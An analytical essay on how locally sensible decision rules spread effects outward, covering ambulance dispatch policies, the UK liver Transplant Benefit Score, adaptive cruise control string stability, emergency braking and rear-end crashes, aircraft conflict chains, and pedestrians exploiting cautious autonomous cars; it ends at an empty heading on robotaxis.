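Chaiken (1971) proved in *Allocation of Emergency Units* that always sending the closest unit does not necessarily minimise average travel time. Carter, Chaiken and Ignall (1971) considered two units that each answer calls from their own area, and from the other's area when the other unit is busy. In *Response Areas for Two Emergency Units*, a RAND report published in *Operations Research* the following year, they calculated where the boundary between the two areas should run.

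MIT OpenCourseWare's *Spatially Distributed Queues* gives the solution for the case in which an outside service takes any call that finds both units busy. Unit 2 should answer a call even if unit 1 is closer, as long as the difference in travel time is less than

$$s_0=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,(T_2-T_1)$$

Here λ is the rate at which calls arrive, and μ is the rate at which a busy unit finishes them. *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> are the average travel times of unit 1 and unit 2 to a call anywhere in the city. The fraction, which the lecture slides write in an equivalent form, is the probability that another call arrives before a busy unit is free. In the invented example, that probability is *q* and the difference in travel times is 13 − 7 = 6 minutes, so the formula gives the same rule: send the farther ambulance if it would take less than 6*q* extra minutes to arrive.

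MIT's *Nonhomogeneous Rectangular City Example* applies the model to an invented city two miles long, in which half of all calls come from a strip at the eastern end. The best boundary lies 0.08 miles closer to the eastern unit than the halfway line, so the western unit takes a few calls for which it is slightly farther away. By the formula, no caller's ambulance travels more than about 0.16 miles extra. Average travel distance falls by only 0.173 per cent, but the difference in workload between the two units falls by 15.87 per cent. Practitioners have used the method mainly to reduce that difference.

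*Dynamic ambulance dispatching* (Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei, 2016) aimed to reduce the share of late arrivals, and reported a much larger effect, though on a different measure from the earlier work. The Dutch target for the most urgent calls is 15 minutes. Services reserve three of those minutes for answering the call and getting the crew moving, leaving the ambulance 12 minutes to reach the patient.

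Their rule first finds the free ambulances that can arrive in time, then sends the one that the rest of the region can best do without. If *k* free ambulances can reach an area in time, and the area produces a share *d* of all calls, then removing one of them reduces the area's coverage by

$$d\,(1-b)\,b^{\,k-1}$$

where *b* is the fraction of time an ambulance is busy. With *b* at 0.3, an area's only ambulance covers 70 per cent of the area's calls, and taking it away loses all of that. Taking one of three loses coverage for only about 6 per cent of the calls. The rule adds up these losses over all the areas an ambulance could reach in time and sends the ambulance with the smallest sum.

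Jagtenberg and her co-authors tested an alternative to sending the nearest free ambulance in a simulation of the Dutch region of Utrecht, with 217 postcode areas, 19 ambulances and a call every ten minutes on average. The alternative reduced late arrivals from 5.3 to 4.3 per cent but raised the average response time from 390 to 535 seconds. Per thousand calls, ten fewer patients wait too long, but total waiting time grows by 40 hours, or about four hours for each late arrival avoided.

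The reason is the 12-minute limit. An ambulance that arrives after 11 minutes counts the same as one that arrives after two, so the rule lets patients wait longer as long as an ambulance still reaches them within the limit. Patients who cannot be reached in time can fare even worse. *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, Jagtenberg's (2016) dissertation on the same work, describes a part of the region that only one base can reach within the limit. If that base's ambulance is out, a related policy will often send one from the west instead of the next closest one, because sending the closer ambulance would leave the whole east of the region uncovered. A patient who was already going to wait too long then waits even longer, without making the score any worse.

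That related policy came from a Markov decision process, a method that values each possible state of the fleet by the results it is likely to lead to. The states cover every combination of busy and free ambulances for every possible call location. With eight ambulances there are about 56,000 states, and one round of the calculation took 70 minutes. With nineteen there would be over 100 million, so the larger test used only the simpler coverage rule. When Jagtenberg set the Markov model to minimise average response time instead, its results for eight ambulances were very similar to those of the nearest-ambulance rule. Together with the tiny saving in the MIT example, this suggests that looking ahead may do little to shorten the average wait but help considerably in meeting a target with a cut-off.

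Jagtenberg and her co-authors do not claim that their coverage rule is better in practice, and according to the dissertation, most decision-makers would probably prefer to send the nearest ambulance because the coverage rule leads to some very long waits. The dissertation also compares both rules with a dispatcher who knows every future call, a standard no real dispatcher could fully match. The nearest-ambulance rule produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as this perfect foresight, and the coverage rule about 1.9 times as many.

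A dispatch policy that looks ahead using a poor estimate can do worse than one that doesn't look ahead. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) reviews a 2007 policy that scores each zone by how many ambulances are close to it relative to demand. For the most urgent calls, the policy sends the nearest ambulance. For other calls, it considers the ambulances within a time limit and sends the one whose departure leaves the worst-covered zone with the best score. A later test found that this policy could perform worse than always sending the nearest ambulance.

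Guigues and his co-authors propose a score that tracks the number of free ambulances at a station over time, with a penalty whenever a call comes in and none is free. Using data from a large city's ambulance service, they report better results than nine earlier policies in most cases. They say their figures are examples, not guidelines for dispatchers, because for most kinds of emergency nobody can yet predict accurately how a delay affects the patient.

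*Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) trains a policy to choose which ambulance to send and where free ambulances should wait, with the aim of minimising average response time. Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026), in *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, study cardiac arrests in Hong Kong, where traffic makes it hard to know which ambulance will arrive first. Always sending two protects the patient if one is delayed, but leaves one fewer crew for other patients. Their system sends a second ambulance only if it might plausibly arrive before the first by more than a set margin. In tests on historical records, it achieved a better balance between response time and ambulances used than policies based on fixed areas or on Google's travel times.

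### Does the patient on the phone have a claim to the nearest ambulance?

A patient who waits six minutes for an ambulance when another was four minutes away has an obvious reason to complain. The dispatcher knows that this patient is ill but not whether a second person will call. Doctors do not usually withhold treatment from one patient because another might turn up.

One reply is that the second callers are real people too, even if nobody can name them yet. In a thousand cases like the invented example, with *q* at ½, sending the farther ambulance adds a total of 2,000 minutes to the first callers' waits and takes a total of 3,000 minutes off the waits of about 500 second callers, who may be just as ill.

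A related reply, which works only for people in the busy zone, is that anyone might be the first caller or the second, so everybody should prefer the rule with the shorter expected wait. A resident of the quiet zone could reasonably reject the rule, because their ambulance has left and they would wait 15 minutes instead of 5 if they were the second caller. Jagtenberg makes a similar point about ambulance planning in general, where most models maximise the number of people served and so favour cities over remote areas.

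Ambulance services do not treat a caller's claim to an available ambulance as absolute. As Guigues and colleagues explain, a dispatcher with few ambulances left may keep a less urgent call waiting in case a more urgent one comes in. The medical evidence partly supports this. Studies of cardiac arrest show that survival falls as treatment is delayed, but for other emergencies researchers have often found no statistically significant link between response time and survival. This does not prove that delay is harmless, and a longer wait can prolong a patient's pain even if it does not affect survival.

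The most practical answer is to send the nearest ambulance to the most urgent patients and consider future calls only when dispatching to the others. This may not sacrifice much performance. *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors* describes an optimised policy that could choose any ambulance and outperformed the nearest-ambulance rule. It still sent the closest suitable ambulance to almost all patients classified as high-risk, with exceptions in roughly 5 to 9 per cent of cases as the share of advanced ambulances grew. Distance mattered less for patients classified as low-risk. But the classification is based on a telephone conversation, so a seriously ill patient misclassified as low-risk would bear the delay.

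This compromise does not settle what to do with two equally urgent patients. The complaint seems strongest against the 12-minute rule, because a patient who cannot be reached within 12 minutes gets a slower ambulance than necessary, and the rule does not count the extra wait.

### The UK liver score

A donor liver can usually help only one patient, so giving it to one person takes it from others on the waiting list. Until 2018, UK hospitals offered livers to the transplant centre for their area, which chose among its own patients by need. A patient elsewhere might have gained far more from the same organ. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for livers donated after brain death. For most patients on the ordinary waiting list, a calculation called the Transplant Benefit Score determines who is offered the liver.

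The score compares two predictions. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, used the national transplant registry to build one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. The benefit is the difference between the two:

$$B_H=\int_0^{H}\left[S_{\text{with}}(t)-S_{\text{without}}(t)\right]dt$$

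*S*(*t*) is the probability that the patient is still alive after *t* years, with or without the transplant, and the integral adds up the expected extra time alive. The calculation stops at *H*, which is five years in the UK score. If a transplant gives someone forty more years, the score therefore counts only the first five.

Invented figures illustrate the effect of the cut-off. A younger patient has a constant death rate of 15 per cent a year without a transplant and 2 per cent with one. For an older, sicker patient, the rates are 30 per cent and 6 per cent. The table gives the expected years of life each would gain from a transplant.

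| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 8.3 |

If the score counts survival over only five years, the liver goes to the older patient, but if it counts fifteen years or more, the liver goes to the younger one. Over five years, the two would survive for similar lengths of time with a transplant, on average 4.8 years for the younger patient and 4.3 for the older. They differ more in how long they would survive without one, which is 3.5 years for the younger patient and 2.6 for the older. A score meant to measure benefit then mostly measures urgency, and younger people often survive longer with a failing liver.

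AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* cites Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, who told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 cannot score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill". According to the article, patient groups had warned about the bias, and a 2024 study in *The Lancet* confirmed it.

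Published criticism began earlier, with a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* titled *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. In it, Attia, Rowe and colleagues challenged the plausibility of the scheme's results and called for transparency, so that patients and clinicians can understand the basis for decisions. In July 2023 the journal printed a letter about the score from Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, transplant specialists in Leeds and London, along with the critics' reply. One of the specialists had also worked on the registry study behind the score.

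The case for the score rests on its effects on the whole waiting list. Before the change, researchers simulated allocating livers by need, by expected survival after the transplant, by benefit, and by the existing system of local choice. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life. Once the scheme was running, livers did move from younger to older patients, but short-term deaths on the list fell and death rates became similar across age groups. Someone who thinks preventing deaths on the list comes first could defend the score on those results alone. The claim about years of life is harder to assess because it depends on how many years after a transplant the simulation counted.

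A longer horizon would not necessarily put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who received a transplant with patients who did not. Recipients aged 18 to 29 gained an average of 4.93 years and those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.30, mainly because younger patients lived longer without a transplant (7.64 years against 4.81). These averages also count survival only up to a fixed time, so they leave out the decades in which a young recipient would gain most. Recipients and non-recipients may also differ in health. Still, the figures suggest that the five-year limit explains only part of the age difference.

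Extending the limit also has drawbacks. Predictions for twenty years ahead are less reliable than predictions for five, and they depend on data from patients who had their transplants under older medical practice. A longer limit would also move priority away from older patients, some of whom would die before another liver became available. Better statistics can't settle how much a year of life in the distant future should count against a death this year, so the choice of limit is partly a value judgement.

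The scheme was still in use in 2026, when *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* described its rules. The score does not apply to super-urgent patients, who would not live long without a transplant and come ahead of the ordinary list in order of waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go first to the local transplant centre and then to linked centres, and each centre chooses the recipient itself. A centre can give one of these livers to a young patient whose score is too low for a national offer, but that patient's chances then depend on which organs the centre receives and who else is waiting there.

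## How one safe manoeuvre creates danger for the vehicles behind and around it

When a car brakes on a motorway, it affects the next driver within a second or two, and that driver's reaction affects the one behind. A car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead throughout and still slow down more than that vehicle did, passing a larger drop in speed to the traffic behind. Hard braking can also cause a crash with the car behind, and an aircraft that turns to avoid another can enter the path of a third.

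### How a small slowdown grows

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the driver's chosen speed and slows the car when it gets too close to the one ahead. Most systems aim for a constant time gap, so they keep a greater distance at higher speeds.

Suppose the car ahead suddenly slows from 50 to 44 mph, a drop of 2.7 metres per second. With a time gap of 0.82 seconds, the following car now needs 2.2 metres less distance. But if it slows gradually, with a typical lag of 3 seconds, it comes about 8 metres closer before the two speeds match, 5.8 metres more than the shorter gap allows. To recover that distance, it has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while. The third car then has to deal with a drop of more than 6 mph, and the same thing happens again.

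Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if disturbances do not grow in this way. They treat a speed change as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations and compare the size of each oscillation in one car with its size in the next. If *G*(*jω*) describes how the second car responds at frequency *ω*, string stability requires

$$|G(j\omega)|\le 1\quad\text{for every }\omega$$

A ratio slightly above 1 may be imperceptible between two cars, but the effect compounds along the line. If each car amplifies a drop in speed by 10 per cent, a drop of 2 km/h grows to about 13 km/h after 20 cars, an increase by a factor of 1.1<sup>20</sup>, or about 6.7. If each car reduced the drop by 10 per cent instead, about a quarter of a km/h would be left.

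Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. The manufacturers' software was secret, so the researchers drove each car behind a lead car that changed speed on a schedule, and fitted a model to its responses. Leaving out a sensor delay of up to a second, the model is

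$$\dot v=k_1\,(s-\eta-t_hv)+k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}}-v)$$

The left side is the car's acceleration. The car corrects its distance *s* from the vehicle ahead at a strength *k*<sub>1</sub>, and the difference in speed at a strength *k*<sub>2</sub>. The time gap is *t<sub>h</sub>*, and *η* is the distance it would keep at a standstill. Without the delay, some algebra reduces the stability requirement to

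$$k_1t_h^2+2k_2t_h\ge 2$$

For the values Gunter and colleagues fitted, the left side ranges from 0.30 to 0.90. The sensor delay makes the requirement stricter still. All seven cars were unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distances their drivers could select.

A longer gap should slow the growth, and for most of the cars it did. But the fitted values also show that every car reacted more weakly to speed differences at its longest setting. In a full-size sedan, *k*<sub>2</sub> fell from 0.338 to 0.167, which cancelled much of the advantage of the longer gap. A weaker reaction probably makes the ride more comfortable.

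The researchers then put seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car, all at the shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each car behind braked harder than the one in front. The seventh slowed by more than 25 mph, so the drop in speed grew by roughly 23 per cent per car. At that rate, a dip of 1 mph would bring the twentieth car to a standstill. Nobody crashed, but the last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its ACC, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over just when the wave was at its worst. The fitted model underestimated the slowdown, predicting a speed of nearly 34 mph for that car.

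An unstable system does not amplify every disturbance. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that a luxury electric car's ACC was also unstable, but that simulated lines of cars of moderate length still damped some disturbances. Whether a wave grows depends on its frequencies, so a short test with one type of braking can make an unstable system look safe.

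### Are human drivers any better?

Traffic jams formed without an accident or a lane closure long before adaptive cruise control (ACC) existed. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment in which 21 cars drove around a ring track. A stop-and-go wave formed within 93 seconds, and one specially controlled car later damped it. The drivers were told to close any widening gap, which probably encouraged the wave, and on a ring the same cars meet it repeatedly.

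*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for a line of 25 human drivers in Hefei, China. Small speed changes faded as they passed along the line, and no wave formed. When the researchers simulated cars with a commercial ACC model behind the same kind of leader, six bands of slow traffic appeared and intensified. Across the simulated scenarios, fuel consumption was roughly 2.7 to 5 times as high with the amplifying ACC.

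Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how people vary their following distance. Above a certain speed, the longest distances that drivers keep rise more steeply with speed. The extra room can absorb a small slowdown before the next driver has to brake. The ACC systems in a public database of 22 production models kept a nearly constant time gap instead.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers had to simulate the lines of ACC cars because there is no large set of recordings of them on ordinary roads. The simulation used parameters from a seven-car study by Gunter and colleagues, which fitted its models to driving at 49 to 55 mph, whereas the leader in the Hefei run averaged only 24 mph. Also, if spare room damps the waves, a controller could keep that room too, without copying the irregularity of human driving.

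The CIRCLES project tried to build a controller that would damp waves in real traffic. In November 2022, it ran 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville for five days, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. Standard adaptive cruise control reacts to the vehicle directly ahead. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the project added estimates of traffic further down the road so that a car could slow early and gently. The designers chose each car's behaviour to smooth traffic as a whole, which brings the calculation closer to a system-wide optimum.

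As part of the experiment, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) found in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that a single car driving differently in one of four lanes reduced speed oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles. Roadside equipment tracked all the vehicles on that stretch, so the researchers could measure the effect on drivers outside the project. They measured speeds, not injuries, so any gain in safety is inferred from the smoother flow. CIRCLES also aimed to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10 per cent, but any claim to have reached that target depends on models that estimate fuel use from vehicle movements.

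### Braking in time and getting hit from behind

Automatic emergency braking can prevent a crash with the vehicle ahead by braking late and hard, which leaves the driver behind less room to stop. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 14 metres per second. If the driver in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, that car stops in 24.5 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes at 7 metres per second squared and needs 35 metres to stop, so a gap of 10.5 metres is enough. If an emergency system brakes the front car at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 12 metres, and the driver behind needs a gap of nearly 23 metres. A driver following 15 metres behind would stop safely in the first case but crash in the second.

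*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared crash rates for cars with and without these systems, using police reports from 22 states for 2010 to 2014. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers.

| System | Change in hitting the car ahead | Change in being hit from behind |
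|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −13% |
| Low-speed emergency braking, no warning | −43% | −12% |
| Warning and emergency braking | −50% | +20% |

The pattern fits the stopping distances fairly well. The low-speed system worked only up to 19 mph (about 30 km/h), where hard braking shortens the front car's stop by about 4.5 metres, compared with 12 metres at 50 km/h. A warning may prompt the driver to brake earlier and more gently, which gives the driver behind more time. But the low-speed figure comes from comparing Volvos with other manufacturers' luxury cars, so differences between the cars or their owners could explain part of it.

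Cicchino reports the two roles separately. If a car without the system hits others as often as others hit it, then halving one rate and raising the other by a fifth reduces its rear-end crashes by 15 per cent. For traffic as a whole, the result depends on how many cars have the system. If *p* is that share, cars follow one another at random and the two effects are independent, the number of rear-end crashes is multiplied by

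$$(1-0.5p)(1+0.2p)$$

The total falls by 3 per cent with one car in ten equipped and by 40 per cent with all cars equipped. So on these assumptions, emergency braking reduces the total even when few cars have it, although more drivers run into the back of equipped cars. This calculation leaves out crashes further back, for example when the second car stops in time but the third does not.

Later studies from the institute have focused on the striking car. Cicchino and Kidd (2024) examined more than 160,000 rear-end crashes to see whether the systems worked equally well when the vehicle ahead was a car, a truck or a motorcycle. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023), a study of pickup trucks, used crashes in which a pickup was hit from behind as one of its baselines, which assumes the system does not affect such crashes. If Cicchino's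 20 per cent increase also applied to pickups, a true 50 per cent reduction in striking would look like 58 per cent, because 0.5 divided by 1.2 is 0.42. The study also calculated crash rates per registered vehicle, so it did not rely on this assumption alone.

Automated vehicles had a reputation for being hit from behind before anyone properly compared their rate with that of human drivers. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) found that automated test vehicles in California were hit from behind 17.2 times per million miles between 2014 and March 2020, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers. The human drivers' cars carried cameras and sensors, so the study could count minor collisions for both groups.

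Much of that gap may come from where the companies tested. In business and industrial districts, the human rate was 7.6. Waymo's test cars, which drove mainly along suburban commercial roads, had a rate of 10.4, and the uncertainty ranges for the two rates overlapped. Cruise, testing in central San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, for which Goodall had no good human comparison.

Goodall also separated moving vehicles from stopped ones. While moving, automated vehicles were hit at a rate similar to that of human drivers in busy districts. While stopped, they were hit 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human drivers in business districts. This suggests that the problem was stops other drivers did not expect, more than unusually hard braking. Journalists had noticed the cars coming to a complete halt at stop signs and before turning right on red. Goodall thought that where and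 when the cars stopped was a plausible cause, but he had no data on human drivers for those manoeuvres.

More recent figures are better for the automated cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit a Waymo car from behind 13 times, a rate 40 per cent below that for human-driven cars. Waymo cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, a rate 91 per cent below that for human drivers.

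The 40 per cent reduction is uncertain because it is based on only 13 crashes. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 65 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, which does not rule out that Waymo cars get hit from behind as often as other cars. Front-to-rear crashes as a whole clearly fell in this comparison, by 70 per cent, with an interval of 53 to 81 per cent. The count of 13 to 2 is lopsided mostly because Waymo cars so rarely hit anyone in front of them.

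These figures do not necessarily conflict with Goodall's. His include bumps too minor to report and mostly come from test vehicles with a person ready to take over. In the records Teoh and colleagues used from several companies, 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes were too minor for their comparison. Automated cars could be lightly bumped more often while stopped and still have fewer crashes that cause serious damage.

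### Knock-on conflicts between aircraft

In air traffic, a conflict is a predicted approach within the minimum permitted distance. One aircraft usually has to change course, and the new course can create another conflict. Researchers measure this chain reaction with the domino effect parameter:

$$\text{DEP}=\frac{N_{\text{with}}}{N_{\text{without}}}-1$$

*N*<sub>without</sub> is the number of conflicts in a simulation where every aircraft keeps its original course. *N*<sub>with</sub> is the number when the same aircraft manoeuvre to avoid one another. A value of 0 means that the manoeuvres add as many conflicts as they remove, and a value of 1 means that they double the number of conflicts. The value can be negative, because a turn that resolves one conflict sometimes prevents a later one.

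An invented example shows why the value depends so strongly on density. An aircraft moves 6 nautical miles sideways to avoid another that is crossing its path. Other aircraft are flying beside it on parallel tracks, and all of them must stay at least 5 miles apart. If the tracks are 8 miles apart, the aircraft ends up 2 miles from its neighbour, which then has to move 3 miles away. The neighbour is now exactly 5 miles from the next aircraft, which does not have to move.

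| Distance between tracks (nautical miles) | Further aircraft that must move | Total conflicts | DEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5.5 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

Each aircraft absorbs as much of the movement as it has spacing beyond the minimum. Reducing the spacing from 8 miles to 6 increases traffic by a third but raises the number of knock-on conflicts from one to five. At 5 miles there is no spare spacing, so every aircraft in the row must shift. Real aircraft can also climb or turn the other way, so real chains of conflicts are usually harder to predict than this one.

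Knock-on conflicts matter most in decentralised airspace, where aircraft keep themselves apart instead of following a controller's instructions. *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace* (Sunil, Maas and colleagues, 2016) uses the domino effect parameter to derive a model of how much traffic such airspace can hold. *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2017) adds the effect of the avoidance rule, since the same traffic can produce longer or shorter chains of conflicts under different rules. Later simulations varied how aircraft detected conflicts, in which direction they avoided them and how widely their speeds differed. A model of this type estimated the chain reactions accurately in each case, so engineers can estimate an airspace's capacity from simulations of light traffic,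 without simulating it at its most crowded.

A chain of manoeuvres can also stay limited when aircraft keep arriving indefinitely. Hand, Mao and Feron (2010), in *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes*, modelled crossing flows in which each aircraft in turn moves left or right, whichever requires the smaller shift. They proved upper bounds on how far any aircraft has to move. The proof covers orderly streams of aircraft flying at the same height and at constant speed, not traffic crossing in every direction.

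### When a disturbance dies out

Suppose each avoidance manoeuvre causes *r* further conflicts on average. One original conflict then leads to an average total of 1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … conflicts, or 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at 0.8 it is 5. At 1 or above, the average total is limited only by the number of aircraft in the airspace. The amplification between cars has the same threshold at 1, but it measures the size of the disturbance rather than the number of vehicles it reaches.

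Under the stability formula, correcting speed differences at a strength of at least 1/*t<sub>h</sub>* is enough to keep a car with a constant time gap from amplifying disturbances, provided it also corrects its distance and has no sensor delay. The seven commercial cars reacted at only 13 to 41 per cent of that strength. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) extends this kind of stability guarantee to a more complex controller.

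Cars that exchange data by radio can react sooner and so follow more closely. In simulations in *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew as they passed down the line of cars when the time gap was 0.2 seconds, but not when it was above 0.4 seconds. A conventional controller amplified disturbances in the same aggressive driving test.

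If keeping a small fixed gap between cars matters more than stability, engineers can limit the number of cars in the line. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) allows disturbances to grow and calculates how much harder each car must brake than the one ahead, to find where the line reaches its physical limits. For example, if the lead car brakes at 2 metres per second squared and each car must brake 10 per cent harder than the one ahead, the fifteenth car behind the leader would have to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared, which is about the limit on a dry road.

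Rear-end crashes depend on a different threshold, the gap the driver behind needs to avoid a collision. In the earlier example, that driver needed nearly 23 metres when the car in front made an emergency stop. If the following car also had emergency braking and reacted in 0.3 seconds, just over 4 metres would be enough. The danger from one car's emergency braking therefore depends on the next car's equipment as well as its distance.

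A line of vehicles can be stable from end to end even if some of them amplify disturbances. If four cars each amplify a speed change by 10 per cent, together they increase it by 46 per cent, but a fifth car that reduces it by a third leaves it slightly smaller than it was at the start. A few well-designed cars can therefore calm a stream of ordinary traffic, though the drivers between them still experience the wave as it grows.

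In jam-absorption driving, a car slows down well before it reaches a jam so that the jam has time to clear, but this also disturbs the traffic behind it and can start a second jam further back. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) proposes placing cars with longer time gaps behind the absorbing car, with their number and gaps chosen so that the line as a whole does not amplify disturbances of any frequency. Without enough of these cars, the second jam may still form.

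## How pedestrians, drivers and route choices respond to cautious machines

People adapt over weeks and months to how a machine usually behaves, as well as reacting to single events such as a car braking in front of them. A car that applies the same cautious rule every day is easy to predict. Once pedestrians know that it will always stop, some will step out in front of it. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead cannot account for how its stops will affect what pedestrians do next month.

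### The crossing game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats a street crossing as a game of chicken. In the original game, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing without lights, the pedestrian and the driver both want to go first, and neither wants a collision. Pedestrians usually wait even where they have right of way, because a crash would hurt them far more and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

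*Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019) assigns scores to an encounter between a car and a pedestrian. If only one side goes, that side scores 3 and the side that waits scores 1. If both wait, both score 0. If both go, the car scores −3 and the pedestrian −5. The two outcomes in which only one side goes are stable, because neither side could score higher by changing only its own choice. Traffic law and custom normally determine which side goes at a given place, but if the car always gives way, the pedestrian can go first everywhere.

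Human drivers give way only some of the time, so a pedestrian has to compare a small gain with a small chance of disaster. Let *G* be the value of the time saved by crossing now, *H* the harm of being hit, and *y* the probability that the car yields. Stepping out is worthwhile when

$$G>(1-y)\,H$$

If the gain is 1 and the harm is 1,000, the pedestrian steps out only when the car yields more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If a driver yields 99 per cent of the time, the expected harm of stepping out is 10, ten times the gain. At 99.99 per cent, it is 0.1. Nobody could tell those two drivers apart at a single crossing, but the pedestrian's best choice changes from always waiting to always going.

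A cautious car slows down when pedestrians step out in front of it. At 30 km/h, a kilometre takes two minutes. If ten people step out along the way and each delays the car by eight seconds, the trip takes 200 seconds and the average speed falls to 18 km/h, even though each stop was the least harmful action available at the time. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball considers possible. Pedestrians might take over city centres, with cars dropping people off at the edge. Cities might put up fences and fine people for crossing illegally. Or passengers might decide that the delay is not worth it and go back to driving themselves. This last outcome would itself be a ripple effect, since the cautious car would no longer protect anyone if its owner replaced it with a more dangerous one.

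### Pedestrians who misjudge the car

The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the prediction depends on a few assumptions. An important one is that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. Suppose automated cars always yield and human drivers yield 95 per cent of the time. For a pedestrian who cannot tell them apart, the expected harm of stepping out is 50 times the human drivers' share of traffic, so it falls below the gain of 1 only when fewer than 2 per cent of cars have human drivers. Pedestrians who can recognise automated cars may start stepping out when far more cars still have human drivers, but they have to be right nearly every time. If one in ten of the cars they take to be automated has a human driver, the expected harm is 5, which is still more than the gain.

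Even a car that always yields needs room to stop, and Millard-Ball limits his claim to places where cars have enough braking distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres to stop. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 38 km/h.

The evidence on whether people cross more boldly in front of automated cars is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles with 60 participants. They hesitated in front of automated cars, starting later and taking longer to cross. But when an automated car gave way in the near lane while a conventional car was approaching in the far lane, they tended to cross at shorter gaps. By stopping, the automated car may have drawn them towards a driver who did not intend to stop. In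 an online survey of 493 people in Australia, participants also reported a greater intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers, though people may not act as they say they would.

One proposed remedy is to make the car slightly less predictable. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a controller that treats the approach as a series of games in which the car and the pedestrian each choose to go slow or fast. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but the probability never reaches 1, so the pedestrian can never be certain that the car will give way.

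Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle carrying a safety operator. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to slow down by taking small steps. The researchers recorded 572 moments when pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet, and the pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of them. The model fitted best when avoiding a collision was worth only three seconds of waiting. Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close approach rather than an injury, or relying on the operator to stop the vehicle. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what people would risk in front of a car at normal speed.

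If discomfort is enough to make pedestrians wait, a car might hold its place without threatening to injure anyone. Deliberately creating even a small risk of collision would be much harder to defend. The Munich planner's responsibility term, which gives less weight to the risk to people who create danger, could also deter pedestrians, but only if they knew about it.

### Exploiting and obstructing robotaxis

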